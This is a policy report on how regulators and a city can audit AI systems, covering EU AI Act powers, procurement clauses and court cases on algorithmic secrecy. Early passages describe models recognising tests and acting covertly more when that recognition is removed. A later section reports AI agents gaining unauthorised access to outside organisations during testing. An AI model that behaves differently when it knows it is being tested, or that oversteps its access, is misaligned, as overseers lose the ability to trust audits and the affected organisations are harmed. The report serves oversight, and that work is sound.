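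An auditor can't rely on a model's replies to show whether it has recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models and found that the activations of all six distinguished tests from ordinary conversations to some extent. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to a set of honesty tests contained no sign that it had recognised a test. The strength of the internal signal on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's activations suggested that, in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the model was considering whether it was being tested.

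Researchers agree less about how much awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes experiments in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they removed passages about being tested, and less often when they inserted such passages. An audit of that model would have made it look safer than it was. The effect was partial, and the speaker didn't know why.

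Other results are more reassuring. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" of more than 1%, and a study by Knecht and colleagues finding that a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its behaviour. The results may differ partly because researchers are measuring different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

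Li and colleagues note that a model might also behave worse in a test than in real use, because it has recognised that its actions in the test have no real consequences. An auditor therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that the model behaves somewhat worse in real use than in the test.

The best protection is probably to make tests resemble real use. The city's auditor could take last year's applications, remove the names, change one detail in each and submit them through the ordinary system. Li and colleagues' software is public, so the auditor could use it to check in advance which planned tests a model can easily recognise as tests, and rewrite those. Records of real decisions avoid the problem altogether, but they cover only situations that have already come up.

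## Legal powers to compel access

Some of the best checks on a vendor, such as making it commit to its results before the auditor sees any, work only if the vendor takes part. A regulator with the right legal powers can make it expensive to refuse. The European Commission has had such powers since 2 August 2026 over general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over the most advanced AI.

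Providers of these models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but according to the Future of Life Institute, they got a year to adjust before the Commission could enforce those duties. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, handles most of the enforcement.

### Documents, evaluations and fines

The Commission normally starts by requesting documents. Under Article 91 (SpringLex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024), it can request the documentation that providers already have to keep on how they trained and tested their models, plus anything else it needs to assess whether they comply. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

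If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Scientific Panel. The Commission announced the appointment of the panel's 60 independent experts in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

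An evaluator could learn fairly little about a language model from its source code alone, because most of its behaviour comes from the weights. The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also let the Commission request the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It also sets the deadline and can specify a minimum speed, so a company can't comply by offering an interface too slow for serious testing.

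The Commission can also require the company to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as needed to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the company could track the evaluators' queries and do what Meta reportedly did with the Japanese regulators' searches. But the evaluators would usually have to take the company's word that the logging was off.

Article 92 itself doesn't mention weights, so a provider might argue in court that the Commission has interpreted it too broadly. That argument looks difficult, since the phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad.

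Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell a provider to comply with its duties or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also tell a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that a company can be fined for refusing to provide requested information or access to a model, even if the model is safe.

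The Commission can use its powers to request documents and access before it opens formal proceedings. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market on the basis of a preliminary finding. Before fining a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each new request for documents or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

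### Source code for high-risk systems

These powers cover the general-purpose model underneath the city's benefits system, but not what a separate vendor built around it. National market surveillance authorities supervise most such systems. They can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

The city's system probably counts as high-risk, because the act's list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. For high-risk systems, Article 74 gives the national authority access to the documentation and to the data the vendor used for training and testing. The authority can also demand source code, but only if it needs the code to check the system against the act's requirements and has either exhausted tests and audits based on the vendor's data and documents or found them insufficient.

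Legislators have postponed those requirements, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses like the city's. Until then, an authority has little to check the source code against. Systems that public authorities already use may have longer to comply. The act as adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2030, unless their design changed significantly before then.

Deployers such as the city will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it, and send the results to the national authority. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports the same start date for this duty. The assessment will give the authority a document the vendor didn't write, although the city may have to ask the vendor for much of the information in it.

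### The Mythos dispute

The Commission had already sought access to a model without these powers. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview but did not get access. The model's abilities had set off a debate about cybersecurity, and Anthropic had limited it to selected technology partners and security companies. By contrast, OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Among public bodies, only the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly.

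It isn't clear that Anthropic refused the Commission access. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested it, its spokesperson avoided the question. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. She also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, as saying that the Commission would be able to insist on access from August.

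Britain's access also depended on goodwill. Anthropic didn't let the AI Security Institute test a later model, Mythos 5.1, before its release, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*.

### The first four months of enforcement

The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Three weeks later, on 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*, so the unit has little more than one person per company.

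Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties. His firm represents AI providers in the EU, and he describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build on someone else's model.

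The first hard cases came from the summer's security incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Office asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk reports.

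On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So in its most prominent cases the Commission had not yet gone beyond requesting information under Article 91. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, but the companies released several new models in that time.

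The Commission also seems unsure how to use its strongest power. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations. It asks what access evaluators should have, how long they should stay, and when a provider may redact or delay a report. The Commission can already order a company to give evaluators the same access as an employee, but the order must specify the technical means and conditions. If the Commission gets these details wrong, a company could comply fully and still leave the evaluators unable to answer their questions.

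Hungary has proposed that the EU go further by creating a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts, who would join the work while companies are still developing and testing their models. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that the team could assess risks and slow or stop the development of models it considers dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, argues that companies' voluntary promises are not enough. The proposal comes from an informal discussion paper. It would probably require new legislation, because Article 93 covers restrictions on models already on the market but doesn't provide for resident experts who can halt a training run.

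### Are tests before release exempt?

Hungary's proposal would also settle whether the AI Act covers incidents that happen while a model is being tested before release, which could decide the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Article 2 of the act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that the act doesn't cover them. The New York Times, as summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, called the Hugging Face breach a murky area for enforcement.

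Stanciuc reports the opposing view, from people familiar with the Commission's plans, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 of the act gives this view some support, because it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. If the exemption covered everything before release, it's hard to see why legislators mentioned development.

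The duty in Article 55 falls on the provider of a general-purpose model, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. The lawyers therefore argue, reasonably, that a company must look back at the risks of developing a model once it sells that model, but has no such duty for a model it never releases.

Whether the exemption applies may also differ between models. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident as the company's flagship. If that model was already on sale, OpenAI would find the exemption harder to invoke. An experimental model that only OpenAI's staff had used would be a harder case for the Commission.

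If the broad reading of the exemption prevails, the Commission's powers will be weakest for unreleased models, where embedded evaluators hope to be most useful. The Commission could still ask about an unreleased model in connection with a product on the market, but a company could contest each request.

### Inspections and live tests

Other laws give regulators ways to collect evidence that don't rely as heavily on what the company sends.

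| Law | Who is covered | Most relevant power | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers that offer models in the EU | Order access up to the level of an employee | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for listed uses | Demand source code when other checks fall short | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
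| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Enter premises, copy records and question staff | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services that host users' content, and search services | Watch tests of the service remotely, as they happen | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million |

Where the table gives two amounts, the higher one applies.

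Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission's inspectors can enter a company's premises, copy its records, seal rooms and ask staff to explain how its algorithms work. They may find documents that a lawyer would have left out of a written reply. The Commission can also order remote access to databases and algorithms, and tell a company to preserve documents, as it did with X over Grok. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act don't mention entering premises. The law firm CMS points out that Article 89 lets the AI Office take "the necessary actions" to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, but a company would probably challenge a search based on such general wording.

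These inspection powers now cover ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated a very large online search engine. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher whose analysis Uuk summarises, considers the Digital Services Act the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as harm to minors. The Act doesn't regulate how developers build or train models, so inspectors couldn't use it to investigate a training run. Böswald recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments.

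Even strong powers can take years to produce results. The European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In that time, an AI company might replace its main model several times.

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require a company to run a particular test and let Ofcom view the results remotely as the service produces them. It can also watch the service's algorithms at work. If a regulator had this power over benefits systems, it could give the vendor 1,000 invented applications and see each score as it appeared, so the vendor would have no time to pick out embarrassing results and correct them by hand.

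The company would still run the test on its own machines, and because the regulator has to give notice, the company could prepare a special version of the system in advance. The law tries to discourage this with criminal liability as well as fines. A company commits an offence if it fails to comply with an Ofcom information notice or knowingly provides false information, and a senior manager it has named as responsible can also be liable.

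### Proposals in the United States

Most leading AI developers are American, but US regulators have no comparable powers over them. Three proposals in Congress, described in the news outlet Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would change this. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of them was law by 4 December 2026.

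- **SAFE AI Act (proposed, discussion draft):** would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- **MONITOR Act (proposed):** would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **FRONTIER Act (proposed, revised version):** would include the evaluations and the power to block a model, but no binding federal safety standards.

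Under the AI Act, a company can keep selling its model while the Commission waits for documents, unless the Commission restricts it. If the company needed approval before selling, it would lose sales every week that it held back evidence. But the regulator would also face pressure to approve quickly, which could lead it to rely too heavily on the company's own staff, as the US aviation regulator did with Boeing.

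### Companies based elsewhere

The Commission's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Providers from outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative in the EU. But EU officials have no right to search an office in San Francisco, and they would struggle to collect a fine from a company without assets in Europe.

The Commission's leverage comes mainly from the threat of excluding a model from the European market, where OpenAI and Anthropic both have many customers. That threat is weaker against a company that keeps its most capable model out of the EU or doesn't sell it anywhere. Excluding a model would also hurt European businesses and governments, which have few alternatives of their own.

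Politics may also make the Commission reluctant to impose penalties, which would weaken the threat of them. The Trump administration opposes international AI regulation. The New York Times reported in September that the Commission's leaders had not yet decided whether to regulate more strictly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

### Can a regulator trust what it compels?

A company that fears a fine still handles the evidence. When the Commission orders access to a model's weights, the company's engineers choose which file to provide and build the interface, and its staff do the searching when the Commission asks for incident records. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argues that the act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

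Martino Lena points out that companies also decide what their results mean, and that the EU's code of practice leaves them a lot of discretion. When OpenAI tested the dangerous capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks it refused. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 50 and fails 20. OpenAI's method would give a score of 80%, while a company that counted refusals as failures would report 30%. OpenAI's method is the more cautious one, and the company disclosed it. But a regulator couldn't compare the two companies from their scores alone, and would need the transcripts or its own tests.

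Whether penalties give companies enough reason to be honest depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company has a turnover of €20 billion, so the maximum fine is €600 million, and hiding a bad result would protect €200 million in profit. Considering only the money, the company would gain by hiding it unless the chance of detection and a full fine was above one in three. Regulators often fine companies less than the maximum, and the chance of being caught and fined would then have to be higher.

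Evidence from outside the company can raise that chance. An employee might use the AI Office's whistleblower channel, or a company that builds on the model might complain that the model does not behave as documented. Evaluators can query the public service through ordinary accounts. National authorities can obtain products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them under the EU's general market surveillance rules. Compute providers may also hold records.

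Volkswagen's case shows how such evidence and legal powers can work together. The road tests gave regulators their main reason to threaten to withhold approval for the company's next cars, and that threat helped force an admission that the tests couldn't have forced on their own.

The Commission could order access to both a model's weights and the servers that answer users, run the same prompts on each, and compare the results with those from ordinary accounts. A company hiding a model substitution would have to falsify all three sets of results consistently. This is possible, but it would take more people, any of whom might report it.

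These checks work best for a model that is already in public use. A company's internal tests may leave no trace outside it, and a regulator can't obtain a record that nobody made. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's development where companies make judgement calls, such as when to stop testing, and require them to record each decision. The records would still come from the company, but the Office would know which to expect and could ask about any that were missing.

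## Public contracts that blocked audits, and clauses that prevent it

The city can't fine its vendor, and the EU's requirements for high-risk systems like the city's don't apply until December 2027. Until then, the city's contract mostly determines what it can inspect. Other public bodies have bought systems on terms that left them unable to explain their own decisions, and some discovered this only when someone sued.

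### How a purchase takes away the power to inspect

Suppose the city accepted the vendor's standard contract. A trade-secret clause makes the calculation of the score confidential, so an official who showed the documentation to an auditor would break the contract. Another gives the vendor ownership of the model and its logs, so if the city changes supplier, it loses the record of how it picked families for investigation. A third requires the city to warn the vendor about any public request for documents and give it time to object. A buyer could easily miss the effect of these clauses, because none mentions audits.

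The city may also never have asked for the documents. In 2018 the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman reported on 42 public records requests they had sent to agencies in 23 US states. They asked about six prediction programs, including tools for policing, bail decisions and child protection. Only one jurisdiction supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how the developers had built it. Some contractors claimed trade secrecy, but many agencies had never obtained or created records explaining the tool, and had not insisted on contract terms that would let them disclose such records.

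The remedy for a refusal depends on the reason for it. A better contract can prevent refusals based on a confidentiality clause or a missing document. If the records law lets an agency withhold a document, the remedy is to change the law or persuade a court to read it differently. An agency that simply prefers secrecy can refuse even when it owns the software.

### Secrets that belonged to the vendor

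The Houston school district used scores from the software company SAS Institute to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The scores estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers wanted to check the calculation, but SAS treated its software as a trade secret and refused to show it to them or to the district. The district could therefore dismiss a teacher based on a score that its own staff could not verify.

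It was also reluctant to correct mistakes. Changing one teacher's data would have meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to go to trial on their claim that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He reasoned that if a public body bases such decisions on a secret algorithm, the remedy is to overturn the policy, and that SAS therefore didn't have to reveal its secrets. The district settled later that year. It paid $237,000 in legal costs and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on the scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable. The settlement didn't establish whether the scores had been right.

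Eric Loomis had less success challenging his sentence in Wisconsin. The judge who gave him six years in prison had referred to his high-risk score from COMPAS, whose fairness ProPublica and the tool's developer disagreed about. The developer, citing trade secrecy, refused to tell Loomis how COMPAS weighed the information about him. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis could check the answers and public records behind the score and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

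The court did require a written warning to judges who receive COMPAS scores. Part of the warning is that the developer's secrecy prevents disclosure of how the tool calculates the scores. This may make a judge more cautious, but it doesn't help anyone find an error. A defendant can confirm that the form lists the right number of arrests without knowing whether the program counts an arrest twice.

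A New Jersey appeals court took a different view in State v. Pickett, a murder case. Prosecutors wanted to use results from TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Its maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let the defence's experts read the source code under supervision and take handwritten notes, but they would have been liable for $1 million if any of it leaked. The company also said that reading the code's roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

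In 2021 the court ordered access to the code and related documents under a protective order, which limits who can see the material and what they can do with it. The judges weren't satisfied with studies that tested the program from the outside. Code reviews had already exposed problems in other DNA software, including a program by New York City's medical examiner that discarded some data without telling its users.

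Pickett shows that a court can protect a trade secret and still let the other side examine it. Such orders are more common than vendors' refusals might suggest. In *Access to Algorithms*, Bloch-Wehba (2020) looked at disputes over automated decisions in health care, education, welfare and criminal justice, and found that people had repeatedly obtained key information through the courts. But each first had to suffer a bad decision and find a lawyer. A protective order may also stop the defence from sharing what it learns with later defendants.

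### When records law protects the vendor

Public records laws avoid part of this problem because anyone can make a request, including a journalist the decision doesn't affect. But most of these laws exempt business secrets. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which covers federal agencies, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone else.

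For decades, courts commonly asked whether releasing the information would cause real harm, for example by putting the company at a substantial competitive disadvantage. The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received through the federal food aid programme. A trade group for food retailers intervened and took the case to the Supreme Court, which held that the department could withhold the figures because it had long promised the shops that it would keep this information private.

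A confidentiality clause can therefore affect people outside the agency that signs it. Kortz writes in *Public Money, Private Secrets* that an agency and a company can now effectively opt out of transparency by agreeing that information is confidential, even if that agreement is unreasonable. An official who accepts a vendor's standard wording to finish a purchase may be limiting what a journalist can find out about the system years later.

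Kortz sees some ways around the ruling. Requesters can argue that the information isn't commercial, which worked in a case about surveys of employees' demographics. They can also rely on a 2016 amendment that lets an agency withhold a document only if it can foresee harm from releasing it. The Supreme Court didn't consider the amendment because the newspaper's request predated it. Agencies could also refuse to promise confidentiality.

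State laws govern records requests to American cities, and vendors have intervened in disputes over those requests too. *Countering the Privatization of Public Records* (Stewart and Sanders, 2019) describes how Boeing blocked a request for its lease of public property in San Antonio. In 2015 the Texas Supreme Court allowed Boeing to argue that disclosure would help its competitors, and accepted that argument. The city of McAllen later relied on the decision to withhold how much it had lost on a holiday parade featuring the singer Enrique Iglesias. Texas lawmakers narrowed this exception to disclosure in 2019.

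Governments sometimes offer to help companies in such disputes. When Amazon was choosing a site for its new headquarters, Virginia promised it at least two days' notice of any records request about the company. New York City's development agency offered enough warning for Amazon to seek a court order. Neither deal involved AI, but the same promise in a software contract would give the vendor a chance to go to court before the records are released. Stewart and Sanders call this collusion. That seems too strong for a notice clause alone, since a company may have a legitimate secret to defend. The clause is harder to justify when the government also promises to withhold as much as the law allows, as Virginia did.

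### BOSCO, a refusal without a vendor

Spain's government owned BOSCO, the program that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill, but still kept it secret. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO reports that the applicant qualifies, doesn't qualify, or can't be checked. It gives a reason only when it can't complete the check.

Several rejected applicants contacted Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that investigates public bodies. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026) describes a retired widow who applied on the basis of her income. She was entitled to the discount as a widow and pensioner even if her income was too high, but BOSCO automatically rejected her. After the government made everyone reapply, the number of people receiving the discount fell from 2.4 million to about 1.5 million. The government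 tightened the rules at the same time, so the fall doesn't measure BOSCO's errors.

In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code. The ministry released documents including a functional analysis and a set of use cases, according to the case file in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. In 2019 Civio reported serious errors that had kept eligible people from getting the discount. An auditor can learn a lot from a specification but needs the code to check whether the programmers followed it.

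The government defended its refusal under records law, and two courts agreed. The government claimed copyright in BOSCO and warned that attackers could study the code for weaknesses and use them to reach databases showing who had a disability or had suffered gender-based violence.

Spain's Supreme Court overturned those decisions on 11 September 2025. Its ruling, Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), accepts that the state held the copyright and that disclosing source code can increase security risks. But the law requires a court to weigh such harms against the public interest in access, which the appeal court hadn't done. The Supreme Court then did the weighing itself:

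- Copyright mainly exists to reward creators and let them recover their investment. That purpose carries less weight when a public body writes a program to carry out its own duties.
- The security risk applies to source code in general. If it were enough to justify a refusal, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public program. Outside scrutiny can also uncover weaknesses early, and Spain had published the code of its own Covid-19 contact-tracing app.
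- BOSCO decides who gets help with energy costs, and rejected applicants don't learn why. Because the program is automatic, one mistake can affect many people.

The Tribunal Supremo held that the government's explanation of how BOSCO worked wasn't enough, because only the code would let Civio check in detail whether the program followed the law. The court also suggested ways to limit the harm from disclosure, such as a signed promise to use the code only for the agreed purpose or a duty to keep it confidential.

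This reasoning would probably be less helpful to people checking the city's benefits system. A private vendor has invested its own money and competes for customers, so it would have a stronger claim to secrecy. BOSCO also applies eligibility rules that anyone can read in the law, whereas a fraud check might work less well if applicants knew what triggered a flag. The Supreme Court rejected a lower court's use of an exemption for government inspections because nobody had explained why it applied to BOSCO, but a city defending a fraud system could at least offer an explanation. The ruling also binds only Spanish authorities, and FSFE notes that a Dutch court refused access to the code of an app for watching parliamentary debates.

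Source code would reveal less about the city's system than about BOSCO, whose rules programmers wrote by hand. An applicant who won access to the city's source code might still need the weights, the prompt and the cut-off score.

Civio also had trouble getting the government to obey the ruling. Its *Management Report 2025* states that it still didn't have the code at the end of 2025. The report also counts 1,266 transparency decisions that Spanish authorities had failed to carry out between 2015 and March 2025. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Civio was preparing new requests based on the ruling, including for algorithms used in social security and public employment services. Civio planned to challenge two or three refusals in court.

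### What Rotterdam's files revealed

Outsiders could study Rotterdam's welfare model because the city held the files and released them. The city used the model to score about 30,000 people on welfare each year and choose some of them for investigation. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, but the city later took over its development. Rotterdam therefore had the model and the code when the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for records, and it eventually released both. It had already suspended the system in 2021.

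Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED published their analysis in 2023. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' opinions of people's appearance and language skills. Some of this information came from written comments, but the code told the model only whether the caseworker had written one, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

The model was trained on 12,707 past investigations, which included too few young people to represent young welfare recipients. It combined 500 decision trees, each of which sorts people through a series of questions. Each answer determines the next question, so the effect of one characteristic, such as being a woman, could depend on many others. With the model on their own computers, the journalists could change one detail of an invented person and recalculate the score as often as they liked.

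Outside testers would have had difficulty starting, because they couldn't submit invented welfare recipients and real recipients didn't see their scores. If the city had allowed unlimited queries, testers might have noticed that two very different comments produced the same score, but only if they had guessed that comments affected the score. Queries alone wouldn't have shown which past investigations the model was trained on.

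The files also couldn't show how investigators treated people once the model had selected them. Some of the charts contained training data that Rotterdam hadn't meant to disclose. The data didn't include names, but the mistake supports vendors' and cities' concerns about privacy. A city can let an auditor work with such records in a secure setting without publishing them.

Rotterdam had a choice that Houston's school district never had. The district couldn't have released SAS's code even if it had wanted to.

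### Terms that keep an audit possible

A buyer can prevent most of these problems before signing a contract. The city could ask bidders to accept the following terms, with the time limits adjusted to the purchase.

| Subject | What the city would ask for |
|---|---|
| Audits | An auditor chosen by the city can test the system and inspect its code, settings and training records on ten working days' notice, or at once after a serious incident |
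| Documentation | The vendor delivers its test results, a description of the training data and a list of components before launch |
| Logs | The city owns the record of each application, score and system version, and receives a copy every month |
| Test copy | The vendor maintains a copy with the same model, prompt and cut-off score as the live system |
| Updates | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of changes, and the city can repeat its tests before accepting them |
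| Publication | The auditor can publish its findings, apart from a short list of protected details |
| Subcontractors | Every company that supplies part of the system accepts the same duties |

A clause that lets "the city" inspect the system may not cover a university team that the city hires, especially if the contract also bans disclosure to third parties. A test copy can differ from the live system, so the contract should also let the auditor submit applications through ordinary caseworker accounts. Security fixes can't wait 30 days, but the contract can let the vendor install urgent ones immediately and report them the same day.

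A ban on publishing results can make the other rights much less useful. Oracle began prohibiting customers in its licence from publishing performance tests of its database without permission after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, helped publish unflattering ones in the 1980s. Other software companies copied the term, which lawyers still call a DeWitt clause. If the vendor's licence contains one, the city's contract has to override it explicitly. The contract should also state that it takes precedence over any online terms that staff accept when they log in.

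The city needs a way to enforce these terms without suing, such as withholding part of the price until the documents arrive. If the system costs €400,000 and the city withholds 15%, the vendor has €60,000 at stake, probably more than compiling the files would cost. A breach-of-contract claim would be slower, and the city would have to show what it had lost by not receiving a test report.

The city needs a separate clause for documents it wants to keep after the contract ends. Families may appeal years later, when the vendor has replaced the model or gone out of business. The contract can require the vendor to keep each version of the model for a fixed period or deposit it in escrow.

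### Three sets of rules for buyers

Public buyers can base such terms on model clauses for buying AI, which a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published and then updated in March 2025 to match the final AI Act. The "High-Risk" version is for systems like the city's, and a shorter "Light" version is for those that pose less risk. The high-risk version covers technical documentation, logging and human oversight. It also provides for audits by the buyer or its representative, and requires the supplier to help the buyer explain individual decisions.

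The clauses are voluntary but become binding once both sides sign them. The city could use them to get many of the AI Act's protections well before December 2027. They don't deal with intellectual property, payment or liability, which the main contract has to cover. A broad trade-secret clause in the main contract could therefore undermine the audit right, so the city's lawyers need to read the two together.

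The EU's clauses grew out of a set that Amsterdam developed for its own purchases. Amsterdam's clauses distinguish between "procedural transparency", which covers the choices and data behind a system, "technical transparency", which allows someone to examine its inner workings, and "explainability", which covers the reasons for a result that affects a particular person. The division is useful because people need different information from a vendor. A family that a system has flagged needs to know which facts counted against them. An auditor may need the code and can promise to keep it confidential. Since the family doesn't need the code, the vendor can't use its sensitivity as a reason to tell them nothing.

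The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, tells federal agencies to avoid "vendor lock-in", which means becoming so dependent on a supplier that switching is impractical. It also tells them to protect their rights to government data and to make sure they can monitor a system's performance during the contract. It says they should consider requiring vendors to give notice before adding new AI features.

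These rules would help an agency oversee its own purchases but would do much less for outside auditors. The EU and Amsterdam clauses give more attention to independent inspection and to the people a system affects. A July 2025 presidential order on political bias in language models also asked for purchasing guidance that would avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose "specific model weights". Auditors could still test a system through an interface the vendor controls, but vendors could cite the order to oppose deeper access. Neither the rules nor the order binds cities or states, which write their own purchasing rules.

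### What vendors object to

Vendors worry that a competitor could use a public records request to obtain documents they give to a public body, and commercial requesters do file such requests. A vendor may therefore offer to let officials read its documents on a company laptop without keeping copies. This would protect the vendor but leave the city with nothing to consult when a family appeals or the vendor stops cooperating.

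A better compromise would be to separate the documents in advance. The vendor could mark the few items that would help a competitor, such as source code, and explain why each one is sensitive. The city could publish error rates, the types of data used and the results of audits. Its auditor would see the marked items under a confidentiality agreement, much as the Spanish court suggested for BOSCO. If the vendor didn't have to give reasons, it could mark everything and prevent the city from publishing any of it.

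Cost is a more practical objection. A vendor with 200 cities as customers would struggle to host 200 audits a year, and would pass the cost on to the cities. Several cities could instead share an audit of the common software, and each could separately check its own prompt, data and cut-off score. The contract might limit routine audits to one a year and have the city pay unless the auditor finds a serious breach. Small vendors might still decide not to bid, which could leave the city with fewer offers, or with offers only from large suppliers that can absorb the cost.

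Some fraud-detection vendors also argue that disclosure would help people cheat. That is a good reason to keep the exact cut-off score and the pattern that triggers a flag from the public, but not from an auditor, who wouldn't be using them to claim benefits.

### The company behind the vendor

A city has the most bargaining power before it chooses a vendor, while several companies still want the contract. It can then make audit rights a condition of bidding, so a vendor that refuses them can't win the contract. If the city first asks for those rights after using a system for three years to process benefit payments, it may have to pay extra or accept a refusal, because replacing the system would disrupt the payments.

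Even a well-timed demand may not secure the cooperation of the company that trained the underlying model. Suppose the city pays its vendor €100,000 a year, and the vendor spends €5,000 of that on access to a large developer's model. The developer has no contract with the city and would lose only €5,000 a year if the city cancelled, so it can refuse to negotiate its standard terms with the vendor. A clause covering "all subcontractors" doesn't bind a developer that never signed it, and only makes the vendor responsible if the developer refuses to comply. A careful vendor won't agree to that, and a vendor that signs without considering the risk may be unable to keep its promise.

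A reseller can make the chain of contracts longer. The city may buy through a software marketplace from a vendor that rents the model from a cloud company, which has its own agreement with the developer. Each contract may have different rules about logs and confidentiality. The city should ask bidders to identify every company in the chain and attach the terms that limit what each can disclose. This won't change the terms, but the city will know about them before it signs.

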